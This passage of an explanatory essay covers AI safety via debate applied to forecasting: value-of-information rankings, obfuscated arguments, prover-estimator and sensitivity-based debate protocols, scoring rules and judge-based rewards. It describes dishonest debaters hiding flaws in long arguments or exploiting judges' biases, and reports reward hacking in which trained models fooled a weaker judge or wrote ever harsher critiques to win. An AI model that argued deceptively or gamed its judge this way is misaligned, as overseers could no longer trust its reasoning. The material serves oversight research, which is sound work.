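2. The interviewee thinks of events that might happen by an early date such as 2030, that are at least 10% likely, and that would raise this probability a lot.
3. They choose the best one and state the probability of extinction if it happens.
4. They repeat this for one or two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier event has happened.

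The result is a conditional tree whose branches show how the forecast changes with each answer. FRI staff turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

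The researchers then ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final question from the answer to the nearer one. Write $U$ for extinction by 2100 and $c$ for the nearer event:

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } c),P(U)\big),$$

$$D(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

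$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it equals how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score to improve when they move from probability $p$ to probability $q$, if $q$ is right. A question has a high VOI if its answer would change the forecast a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by its maximum, the value of learning $U$ itself, to compare people with very low and very high forecasts.

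One superforecaster gave extinction a probability of 0.1% and the event with frozen assets and blocked voters a probability of 0.5%, but said that the event would raise the probability of extinction to 10%. Half of their 0.1% therefore comes from cases where the event happens ($0.005 \times 0.10 = 0.0005$). If the event doesn't happen, their forecast falls to about 0.05%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 25% of the maximum.

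This was the most informative question resolving by 2030, averaging 3.55% of the maximum across eight superforecasters. That average depends almost entirely on one person who gave 25%, since the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Questions from the interviews that resolved by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. Even so, the forecasters expected the best of them to remove less than 4% of their uncertainty about extinction. The ranking is also noisy, since a low-rated question that the researchers included at random to check their selection came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

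Alice and Bob can use these rankings to avoid arguing about questions whose answers would change neither of their forecasts. But there is no past frequency on which to base the most important input, $P(U|c)$. One superforecaster thought the event would make extinction a hundred times as likely, while the other seven averaged no change. No record can show who is right. In 2030 they will know whether the event happened, but still not how much it should raise a forecast for 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether people change their forecasts as they said they would, which tests consistency.

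Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting site, lets anyone forecast extinction, four of the nearer events, and extinction conditional on each of the four. A larger crowd may produce a steadier estimate of the link between these events and extinction than eight people did, but it would still be an estimate of what the crowd believes.

### Does splitting make forecasts more accurate?

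Splitting a forecast into smaller questions may change it. Seven of the superforecasters later went through all sixteen combinations of "yes" and "no" answers to four of the top questions, estimating how likely each combination was and how likely extinction would be in that case. A spreadsheet showed them the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied. The group's average was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the survey about seven months earlier. Most of the rise came from two people, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the exercise or events in the meantime could have caused the change. There was no comparison group that skipped the exercise, and the question of extinction by 2100 won't resolve in time to show whether the higher forecasts were more accurate.

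Researchers can measure accuracy on shorter questions, and they can ask a language model the same question in different ways. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions. The main prompt asked the model to consider factors that could move the forecast up or down and to give a range before its final number. Lu found this slightly better than asking directly for a number and a confidence level. Another prompt asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day it resolves, and the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. Writing a fluent story may be a bad way to reach a probability, but the script prompt also described the two forecasters as never wrong, which may have made the model overconfident.

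Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it rewrites a short record containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy tested the agent with and without this record on 400 questions taken from two dates in late 2025. He reports a Brier Index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{mean Brier score}})$, on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The record raised the overall index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The index fell by 0.4 for GPT-5.4, which could be chance.

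Most of the gain came from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the agent also saw the crowd's current probability. On these, the record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. Repeated attempts at the same question also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.09. The record may have helped mainly by keeping the model from moving away from a good starting estimate. Murphy doesn't know why it helped two models and not the third, and mentions better search queries as another possible explanation.

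The record only summarises evidence and has no conditions to multiply, so these gains are little help in judging whether a decomposition like Alice's would be more accurate than a direct forecast. Murphy also tested a method closer to Alice's, in which the model estimates how strongly each piece of evidence favours "yes" over "no" and a formula combines the estimates. This was less accurate than letting the model read its own summary and state a probability. If the same is true of debaters, a judge who insists on a number for every piece gets a forecast that is easier to attack but somewhat less accurate than the one the debater would have given without the table.

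## Can a false forecast hide inside a long chain of sub-claims?

The bridge forecast had only three conditions, so Bob could question all of them. Forecasts of larger events can have many more. Suppose Alice says a plan has a 54% chance of succeeding. Twenty conditions must all hold, and she gives each a probability of 0.97, assuming the earlier ones hold ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$). Bob says 29%, because about 29% of similar plans have succeeded.

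If Bob is right, Alice may have slightly exaggerated the probability of every step, since twenty conditions at 0.94 give $0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$. As with the bridge, he couldn't refute such small exaggerations, because the judge would need records of about 250 similar cases to tell 0.94 from 0.97. Or nineteen of her numbers may be right while one should be about 0.5, which gives almost the same overall probability. Bob would have to find that mistake, but the judge could then easily see it.

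### An error that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people played the debate game in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In these "obfuscated arguments", both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong, and there are too many steps to check. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument existed for every physics question they studied.

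Their simplest illustration uses a number too large for anyone to factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal any factor. Alice still claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. The debate about counting primes doesn't have this problem, because Bob can count the primes in each half himself.

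Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little. For most arguments, though, it is less clear how hard a mistake would be to find. The judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and another who says there must be one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

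The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano partially outlined honest arguments about physics. These outlines had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. They also point out that experts are justified in being 90% sure of many more things than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Much of an expert's confidence comes from experience, which the expert may not be able to turn into steps.

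Long forecasts can hide errors for the same reasons. One mistaken condition can make the conclusion wrong, and a debater can often tell that the conclusion is wrong without knowing why, as Bob does when he compares Alice's plan with similar ones. The judge also can't assume that Bob would have found any mistake, because Bob may have seen too few similar plans to know where to look.

Bob's complaint that "something will go wrong" may be sound, because large projects often fail for reasons nobody predicted. But a dishonest Bob can make the same complaint about a plan that will work, and a judge who always believes him will reject every long plan.

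### Making Alice find the mistake

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a long argument only if checking random steps would expose a flaw. This requires the argument to have few enough steps or to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which loses much of the benefit of examining only one part.

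Prover-estimator debate keeps the zooming in and changes who has to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to say which one is false, only how likely each is to be true. A debate has $d$ rounds and then a final judgment:

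1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw using Bob's probability picks "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers sub-claims and a rule that combines them.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, depending on the answers to the earlier ones.
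4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities assigns "true" or "false" to each sub-claim, and the rule combines these into an answer for the larger claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it at higher stakes.
6. After the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining sub-claim is true, and Alice gains or loses once more on Bob's probability for it.

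Write $p$ for Bob's probability, $z$ for the answer that comes back (1 for true, 0 for false) and $a$ for Alice's call, which is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". With $k$ rounds still to go before the judge's decision, her reward is

$$\rho^{-k}\, a\,(z - p),$$

so the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ in each round. Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's.

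Suppose Alice offers twenty sub-claims that must all be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. In the original game, Bob would have to identify the false one. Here he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each a 95% chance of being true. Under the rule, the whole claim then correctly counts as false. To gain anything more, Alice has to bet against one of Bob's numbers. If she picks a sub-claim at random and says that 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 nineteen times out of twenty and loses 0.95 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

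Bob has to be able to say that errors in the sub-claims are correlated. If he had given each of the 20 sub-claims an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole claim would have had only a 36% chance of being true.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof has two halves. Soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, using a limited amount of extra computation, who holds her expected total reward $V$ to

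$$E[V] \le \frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as we like if Bob computes more. An Alice who always lies earns almost nothing.

Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, if she knows the correct answer to every sub-claim and her decomposition is stable. A decomposition is stable if, whenever Bob's probabilities for all the sub-claims are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the probability they imply for the conclusion is within $\rho\varepsilon$ of the truth.

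For example, take a true claim with one round of sub-claims and $\rho = 4$. If Bob is honest, he gives it probability 1, and Alice earns $1/16$. If he says 0 instead, Alice loses the $1/16$ but says that 0 is too low. If Bob then rates the sub-claims honestly, the rule gives "true", and she earns $1/4$. If he rates them so that the rule gives "false", stability means at least one of his numbers must be off by $1/4$ or more. Alice picks that one and earns at least $1/4$ when the judge decides it. Either way, the lie leaves Bob at least $3/16$ worse off.

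Now suppose Alice correctly claims that twenty conditions all hold. Bob can lie by saying that exactly one is false, which was his honest answer before. None of his numbers is off by more than 0.05, so Alice earns 0.05. She would have earned 0.0625 against an honest Bob, so Bob gains by lying. Setting $\rho = 20$ fixes this, but an honest Alice then earns only $1/400$ in a debate with one round and $1/160{,}000$ in one with three such rounds. A training process would have great difficulty detecting so small a reward.

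The stability condition in the original June 2025 paper required $\rho$ to be less than 1, so errors had to shrink between the sub-claims and the conclusion. It also considered only estimates in which Bob's probability for each sub-claim stays within $\varepsilon$ of the truth regardless of the answers to earlier sub-claims. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper to correct an error in the main theorem. The revised condition instead limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability and allows $\rho$ to be greater than 1.

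The difference matters when errors are correlated. Suppose 99 sub-claims are all true and the conclusion follows if most of them are. If Bob gives each an independent 5% chance of being false, it is still almost certain that most are true. But he could instead claim a 10% chance that 50 of them, picked at random, are all false. Each sub-claim's probability is then off by only about 5 percentage points, while the conclusion's probability is off by 10. No rule for combining sub-claims can shrink errors like these, so the revised condition limits how much they can grow.

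Even after the revision, the soundness result has limits in practice. The proof shows that a good Bob exists by building him from the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way. He also has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and twenty sub-claims have about a million. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose a particular debate that he should have won.

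Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the original problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she praised the technical work but said the difficulty had always been telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Buhl and colleagues partly agree, saying that the protocol returns no answer where stability fails, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often. An overseer who asks for a forecast with twenty conditions could get no answer even if Alice's forecast is the best one available.

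### Measuring how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them or picks one sub-claim at random and continues the debate on that. If he shows that it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false or estimate any probabilities.

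Their example is a claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which the judge will accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. These are all among the two thirds she listed as support. If Bob picks one of those at random, his chance of picking a false one is at least

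$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If Alice is wrong, ten such checks will catch her about 94% of the time. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority. A random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding that error, and Bob must check all 50 papers to be certain of finding it.

The quantity that separates these cases is fractional block sensitivity, which is also what stability measures in the revised version of prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, give every sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$. Take every set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them, and require the weights in each such set to add up to at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that meets this requirement:

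$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such set } B.$$

Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about form one of these sets, so Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a sub-claim she is wrong about.

If the sub-claim that Bob picks has its own sub-claims, he picks one of those in the same way. After $d$ levels, he has reached a false sub-claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so catching Alice reliably takes about $\rho^d$ debates. With three levels of 99 sub-claims each, the full argument has 970,299 final sub-claims. If the sensitivity is 4 at every level, Bob catches a false claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it.

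The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best reply depends on how Alice lies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. The new guarantees also hold for each question separately. This is useful for forecasts, because an overseer may ask about one large decision, and good average performance across questions gives little assurance about that one.

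*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that fragile arguments still require many answers from the judge under any debate rules, as long as the debaters learn the judge's opinions only by asking questions. For an argument with $d$ levels of sensitivity $\rho$, a checker that decides correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is below one half, needs at least $(1-2\delta)\rho^d$ answers. With two levels of sensitivity 20 and 90% reliability, that is 320 answers. The result holds even if the checker sees the whole argument and Bob is honest. It assumes that the final sub-claims are all different, since an argument that used the same fact twenty times would need only one check.

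### Twenty conditions or twenty indicators

In Alice's forecast at the start of this section, all twenty conditions have to hold. To use this protocol, she could turn each condition into a yes-or-no sub-claim, such as "the evidence supports at least 0.97 for condition 7". One false sub-claim is enough to undermine her conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 20.

Suppose instead that Alice has twenty indicators, such as a fall in the currency or a run of resignations from the cabinet, and the judge agrees that the event is likely if more than half of them point to it. She says that sixteen do. Her argument fails only if at least six of those sixteen are wrong, so the sensitivity is $16/6 \approx 2.7$.

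| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that one random check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge's three conditions all hold | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Twenty conditions all hold | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 16 of 20 indicators point to the event | 6 | 2.7 | 38% |
| Two thirds of the papers agree | a sixth of all the papers | 4 | 25% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 | 2% |

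The bridge forecast is less sensitive than the argument from two thirds of the papers, so a short chain causes no difficulty. A long chain is hard to defend but can be easy to attack. If Bob knows that the council has refused the money, he can argue that the bridge won't open because it lacks funding. Only an error about that condition can overturn his argument, so its sensitivity is 1. He loses this advantage if he knows that the plan will probably fail but not which condition will fail.

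Alice can't always replace a chain with a set of indicators, because a bridge needs both money and builders. She can support each condition with several pieces of evidence and let the majority decide, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for sub-claims in general. This makes her less likely to be wrong about any one condition, but there are still twenty conditions, and the forecast fails if any one of them does.

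The majority is informative only if the pieces of evidence are also independent. If sixteen indicators all come from the same mistaken report, checking that each one appears in the report won't reveal the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the protocol can't check independence by asking the judge about the sub-claims. Either someone has to know how the evidence came about, or the debaters have to argue about that separately.

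The combining rule is another weak point. The proofs assume that the rule gives the correct answer to the larger claim whenever all of Alice's answers to the sub-claims are correct. But a rule such as "the event is likely if more than half the indicators point to it" is itself a forecast, and random checks of the indicators can't show that the rule is wrong.

Random checks also help little if Alice slightly exaggerated the probability of every condition. Whichever condition Bob picks, its probability is too high, but the judge can't tell 0.94 from 0.97, so Bob gains nothing. Random checks help more with a single large exaggeration, though Bob may need many debates to find it.

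### Who decides the last sub-claim

Both protocols end with a question to the judge. As in the 2024 protocol, the proofs represent the judge as an oracle and define the correct answer to the final sub-claim as the oracle's answer. This works if the final sub-claim is that 28 of 40 funded schemes started within six months, because a careful judge will check the records. But if it is that steel will be expensive in 2029, the judge can only give an opinion, and the proofs guarantee that the debate's outcome will match that opinion even if it is wrong.

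As with the poll of raters, a debater who relies on a mistake that most judges share will win, even if both debaters and the judge follow the protocol perfectly. Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input as a separate assumption from the absence of obfuscated arguments.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, suggested that Alice may even be able to exploit such mistakes. She writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can steer towards questions that people answer badly. If people's answers to different questions contradict each other, Bob has to either disagree with the judge or be inconsistent himself, and he loses either way. Irving replied that systematic human bias can cause failure before the protocol matters, because checking every branch of the argument would also give the wrong answer. He thought that better protocols might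 resist some kinds of systematic error, and called the problem "a big issue".

If the last sub-claim is about next month, the overseers could wait and use the outcome in place of the judge's answer. The proofs allow any source of yes-or-no answers, so soundness would still hold, but completeness would fail because it requires Alice to answer every sub-claim correctly. Even a well-calibrated Alice will get some yes-or-no forecasts wrong.

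## What changes when debaters argue over probabilities instead of verdicts?

Even a well-calibrated debater gets some yes-or-no forecasts wrong, so it makes sense to let debaters answer with probabilities. But if the judge still only names a winner, the debater with the better probability will usually lose.

### Losing 98% of the time

Suppose a bridge is due for inspection and 98% of bridges in its condition pass. Alice says there is a 98% chance that it will pass, and Bob says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave more probability to what happened, Bob wins whenever the bridge passes, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano noticed this problem in their debate experiments and gave these numbers. Training debaters to win as often as possible would teach Alice to exaggerate too. Both would end up giving nearly 100% to anything more likely than not, and the judge would learn only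 whether they think a claim is more likely than not.

Their remedy is to score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule and train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Under the logarithmic rule, if the bridge passes, Bob beats Alice by $\ln(0.9999/0.98) \approx 0.020$. If it fails, Alice beats Bob by $\ln(0.02/0.0001) \approx 5.30$. Her expected lead is

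$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} - 0.98\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.98} \approx 0.106 - 0.020 = 0.086.$$

The lead is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, which McCaslin and colleagues also used to rank questions. Because the scoring rule is proper, the lead is positive unless Bob states 98%.

Alice's lead comes entirely from the bridges that fail. One failure offsets about 260 passes, so Bob stays ahead until the first one. There is an even chance that he is still ahead after 34 inspections and a 13% chance after 100. Alice needs about 150 inspections for a 95% chance of being ahead, and about 300 before her average lead is two standard errors above zero. With the Brier score, her expected lead is only 0.0004 per inspection, and she would need about 800 inspections to reach two standard errors. The scoring rule will almost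 certainly favour Bob on a single forecast, and a training process can average over thousands of questions only if they resolve.

### Sub-claims that depend on each other

Debaters who state probabilities also need a way to say that two sub-claims can't both be true. Suppose Alice claims the town will open its new bridge by 2030 without raising taxes. She splits this into A, "the bridge will open by 2030", and B, "the council won't raise taxes before 2030". Bob has seen the budget and knows the council must either raise taxes or drop the bridge, but he can't tell which, so he thinks A and B are each 50% likely. If he says only that, a judge who multiplies the two numbers will give Alice's claim a 25% chance, although Bob is sure it is false.

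Barnes and Christiano use a conditioning rule that lets a debater dispute a set of sub-claims without saying which one is false. When one debater poses a series of sub-claims, both debaters give a probability for each, assuming that the debater who posed them is right about the earlier ones. If Bob thinks that either A or B is false but doesn't know which, he can give 50% for A and, assuming A is true, 0% for B. His probability that both are true is the product, which is zero. Prover-estimator debate later relied on the same idea.

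Bob's 0% should count only if A comes true. If the council drops the bridge, it won't raise taxes, so B will be true, and scoring his 0% against that would give him an infinite penalty for a correct analysis. Under this rule, later numbers in a long chain are scored less often. In Alice's earlier forecast for the bridge, her 0.5 for opening on time would be scored only if the council funded the bridge and work started promptly, which has a 56% chance by her own numbers.

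### A confidence for each point

In the 2018 version of debate, a debater wins by showing a flaw in any one of the opponent's points. This works for an argument in which every step must hold, but not for one that combines many weak pieces of evidence, because each piece is easy to dismiss on its own. For arguments of the second kind, Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence.

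For example, suppose that one government in twenty in a certain position falls within a year. Alice lists ten signs of collapse and says that each is 1.5 times as common in governments about to fall as in those that survive. One such sign raises the chance from 5% to only about 7%. If the signs are independent, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 1.5^{10} \approx 3.0,$$

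which is a probability of 75%.

Bob replies that ministers often resign from governments that survive. This is true, and under the one-flaw rule it might win him the debate. But Alice's 1.5 already allows for it, so he has to use records of past governments to show that the right number is lower. Even if he proves that resignations have no predictive value, the other nine signs still give a probability of 67%. With a scoring rule, the judge can penalize Alice for the overstated point without rejecting the rest of her argument.

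Small exaggerations are still hard to refute. If the right number for every sign is 1.3, the probability is only 42%. The signs may also overlap, as they would if a fall in the currency caused the resignations. The conditioning rule helps with overlap if Alice has to state how much each sign adds to the ones before it.

Irving and colleagues wrote that letting one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of it "works perfectly" when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they weren't sure that it works in general. Independent pieces of evidence are close to the simple case, because the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up. Even then, the judge has to understand why ten weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case. Irving and colleagues also said that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that such debates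 couldn't be trusted without experiments. Murphy's test is also discouraging, because his forecasting agent did worse when a formula combined its estimates for each piece of evidence.

### Rewarding debaters with the judge's confidence

In most experiments only the judge states a probability, and the debaters' rewards depend on it. This fixes a fault of win-or-lose judging, which encourages a losing debater to take risks. Irving and colleagues compare such a debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which will probably worsen the final score but is the best chance of winning. Suppose an honest argument would leave the judge 45% confident in Alice's answer. A misleading one has a 30% chance of raising this to 60%, but otherwise the judge sees through it and their confidence falls to 10%. If only the verdict counts, the honest argument always loses and the misleading one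 wins 30% of the time. If Alice's reward is the judge's confidence, the honest argument earns 0.45 and the misleading one averages 0.25.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk on work at Anthropic and New York University, describes training debaters with rewards based on the judge's probabilities. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. The judge can stay at 50-50 when neither side has made a complete case, even if one argued much better. Bowman would accept many undecided debates if that meant the decided ones could be trusted. In a study with people as both debaters and judges, the judges were about 84% accurate, but they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

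The judges in these experiments have a reason to report their real confidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge states a probability for each answer after every turn. The judge's score depends on the final probability given to the correct answer, with 0.05 deducted for each turn used. The debaters' rewards depend on the judge rather than directly on which answer is correct.

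Researchers also have to decide how to turn confidence into a reward. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training in which the reward was the difference between the judge model's logits for the two answers, which equals the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives. This is very different from using the probability itself:

| Judge's confidence in the debater's answer | Probability as reward | Log odds as reward |
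|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | 9.21 |

A log-odds reward gives a debater more for moving the judge from 98% to 99.99% than for moving them from 50% to 98%. This does little harm when the question has a definite answer that the evidence can establish, as in these experiments, because a judge who has seen good evidence should be nearly certain. For the bridge inspection, the judge should stop at 98%. The debater arguing that the bridge will pass has no reason to stop there under either reward, so the opponent must argue the judge back down.

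Early results were encouraging. Anthropic's debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read, and the judge learned from the correct answers during training. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model found most persuasive, without training the debaters or using the correct answers. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The human judges were also better calibrated after a debate than after questioning a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise reports that high-confidence judgments were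 more reliable after a debate.

Rewarding a debater according to a judge's confidence can go wrong over longer training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether her answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

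But Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob, the critic, to 150 words, because without a limit he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post with the same title as the paper that even with the limit, Bob used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a separate set of training runs in which the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as the critic's language grew harsher, though the solutions kept improving. The researchers could see this only because they had the answers to the maths problems.

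Vote shares can also reward a probable forecast as if it were certain. If the evidence supports a 70% chance that a regime will fall, a judge who reads the evidence correctly every time may cast all eight votes for "it will fall". To avoid this, the judge would have to vote on whether the evidence supports 70%, or state a probability directly.

### The agent score difference

A judge can be accurate even if the debate does nothing to discourage lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI system says. In the paper's test on a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be highly accurate on those problems, but would reward a lie as much as the truth.

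They propose measuring the agent score difference (ASD) instead. They run the same question twice, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. If $p_T$ is the judge's final probability for the true answer in the first run and $p_F$ is the judge's probability for the false answer in the second,

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_T - \ln p_F.$$

If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is $\ln(0.8/0.6) \approx 0.29$. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from different runs. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

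Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 school maths problems, using a Brier version of the measure that works out to $2(p_T - p_F)$ and so can't exceed 2. The debates scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, so most of the incentive to be truthful came from what the judge could already work out. A judge who read one side's argument but couldn't ask questions scored 1.23. When the judge could question a single adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers suggest that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The study was small and used one judge model, and the lies came from models told to lie.

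The measure needs someone to label one answer as true. Once a forecast resolves, researchers could use the outcome as the label. But if the bridge fails its inspection, the debater who argued from the 98% pass rate counts as the liar. Such cases average out over many forecasts, as they do with the scoring rule. The 2020 mask mandate question has no outcome that could serve as a label.

### What the score is measured against

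Bowman hopes to train judges on questions with known answers and then use them on harder questions from other fields. He calls it a big open question whether their skill will carry over. If it doesn't, nobody will be able to tell from the debates, because the judge's confidence will still determine the debaters' rewards.

A proper scoring rule has the same weakness if the judge's opinion takes the place of the outcome. Suppose nobody will ever inspect the bridge, so the debaters' forecasts are scored against the judge's final probability. The evidence supports 98%, but the judge distrusts numbers close to 100% and always ends up at 90%. A debater who says 90% now beats one who says 98% by

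$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.98} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.02} \approx 0.084,$$

which is almost exactly the lead that the honest debater had over the one who said 99.99%. The formula is still proper, but the probability it rewards debaters for stating is now the judge's.

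## Does arguing over a range of probabilities work better than a single number?

Inspection records can show that a bridge has a 98% chance of passing. For most forecasts, the evidence is too thin to pick out one number. Alice had good reasons for saying that cars had a 28% chance of crossing the new bridge by the end of 2030, but she couldn't refute Bob if he said 35%. If debaters can offer a range, they don't have to fight over differences like this, and they don't have to claim more precision than they have. But people use "range" for several different things:

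- A range for a quantity, such as "the bridge will cost between £3 million and £7 million". The final bill will fall inside it or outside it.
- A probability range for one event, such as "the chance that the bridge fails its inspection is between 10% and 30%". The bridge will pass or fail, and neither result lies between 10% and 30%.
- The spread of opinion among forecasters, such as "five engineers gave answers from 5% to 40%". Anyone can check this today by asking the engineers.

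Forecasters can agree closely when the evidence is poor. Ten engineers may all say 20% because they read the same report, even if the report is consistent with anything from 5% to 50%. An honest probability range would then be wide, although the engineers' estimates don't differ.

### Arguing about the ends of a range

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn of ten balls. You saw that three of them were red but didn't see the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is therefore at least 30%, and it could be 100%. Two debaters could argue about such a range as follows:

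1. Alice proposes a lower and an upper bound and gives her evidence for each.
2. Bob attacks one bound. He argues either that the range is too narrow, by naming a value outside it that the evidence also allows, or that it is too wide, by defending a tighter bound.
3. The debate continues on that bound alone, and the judge decides whether it stands.

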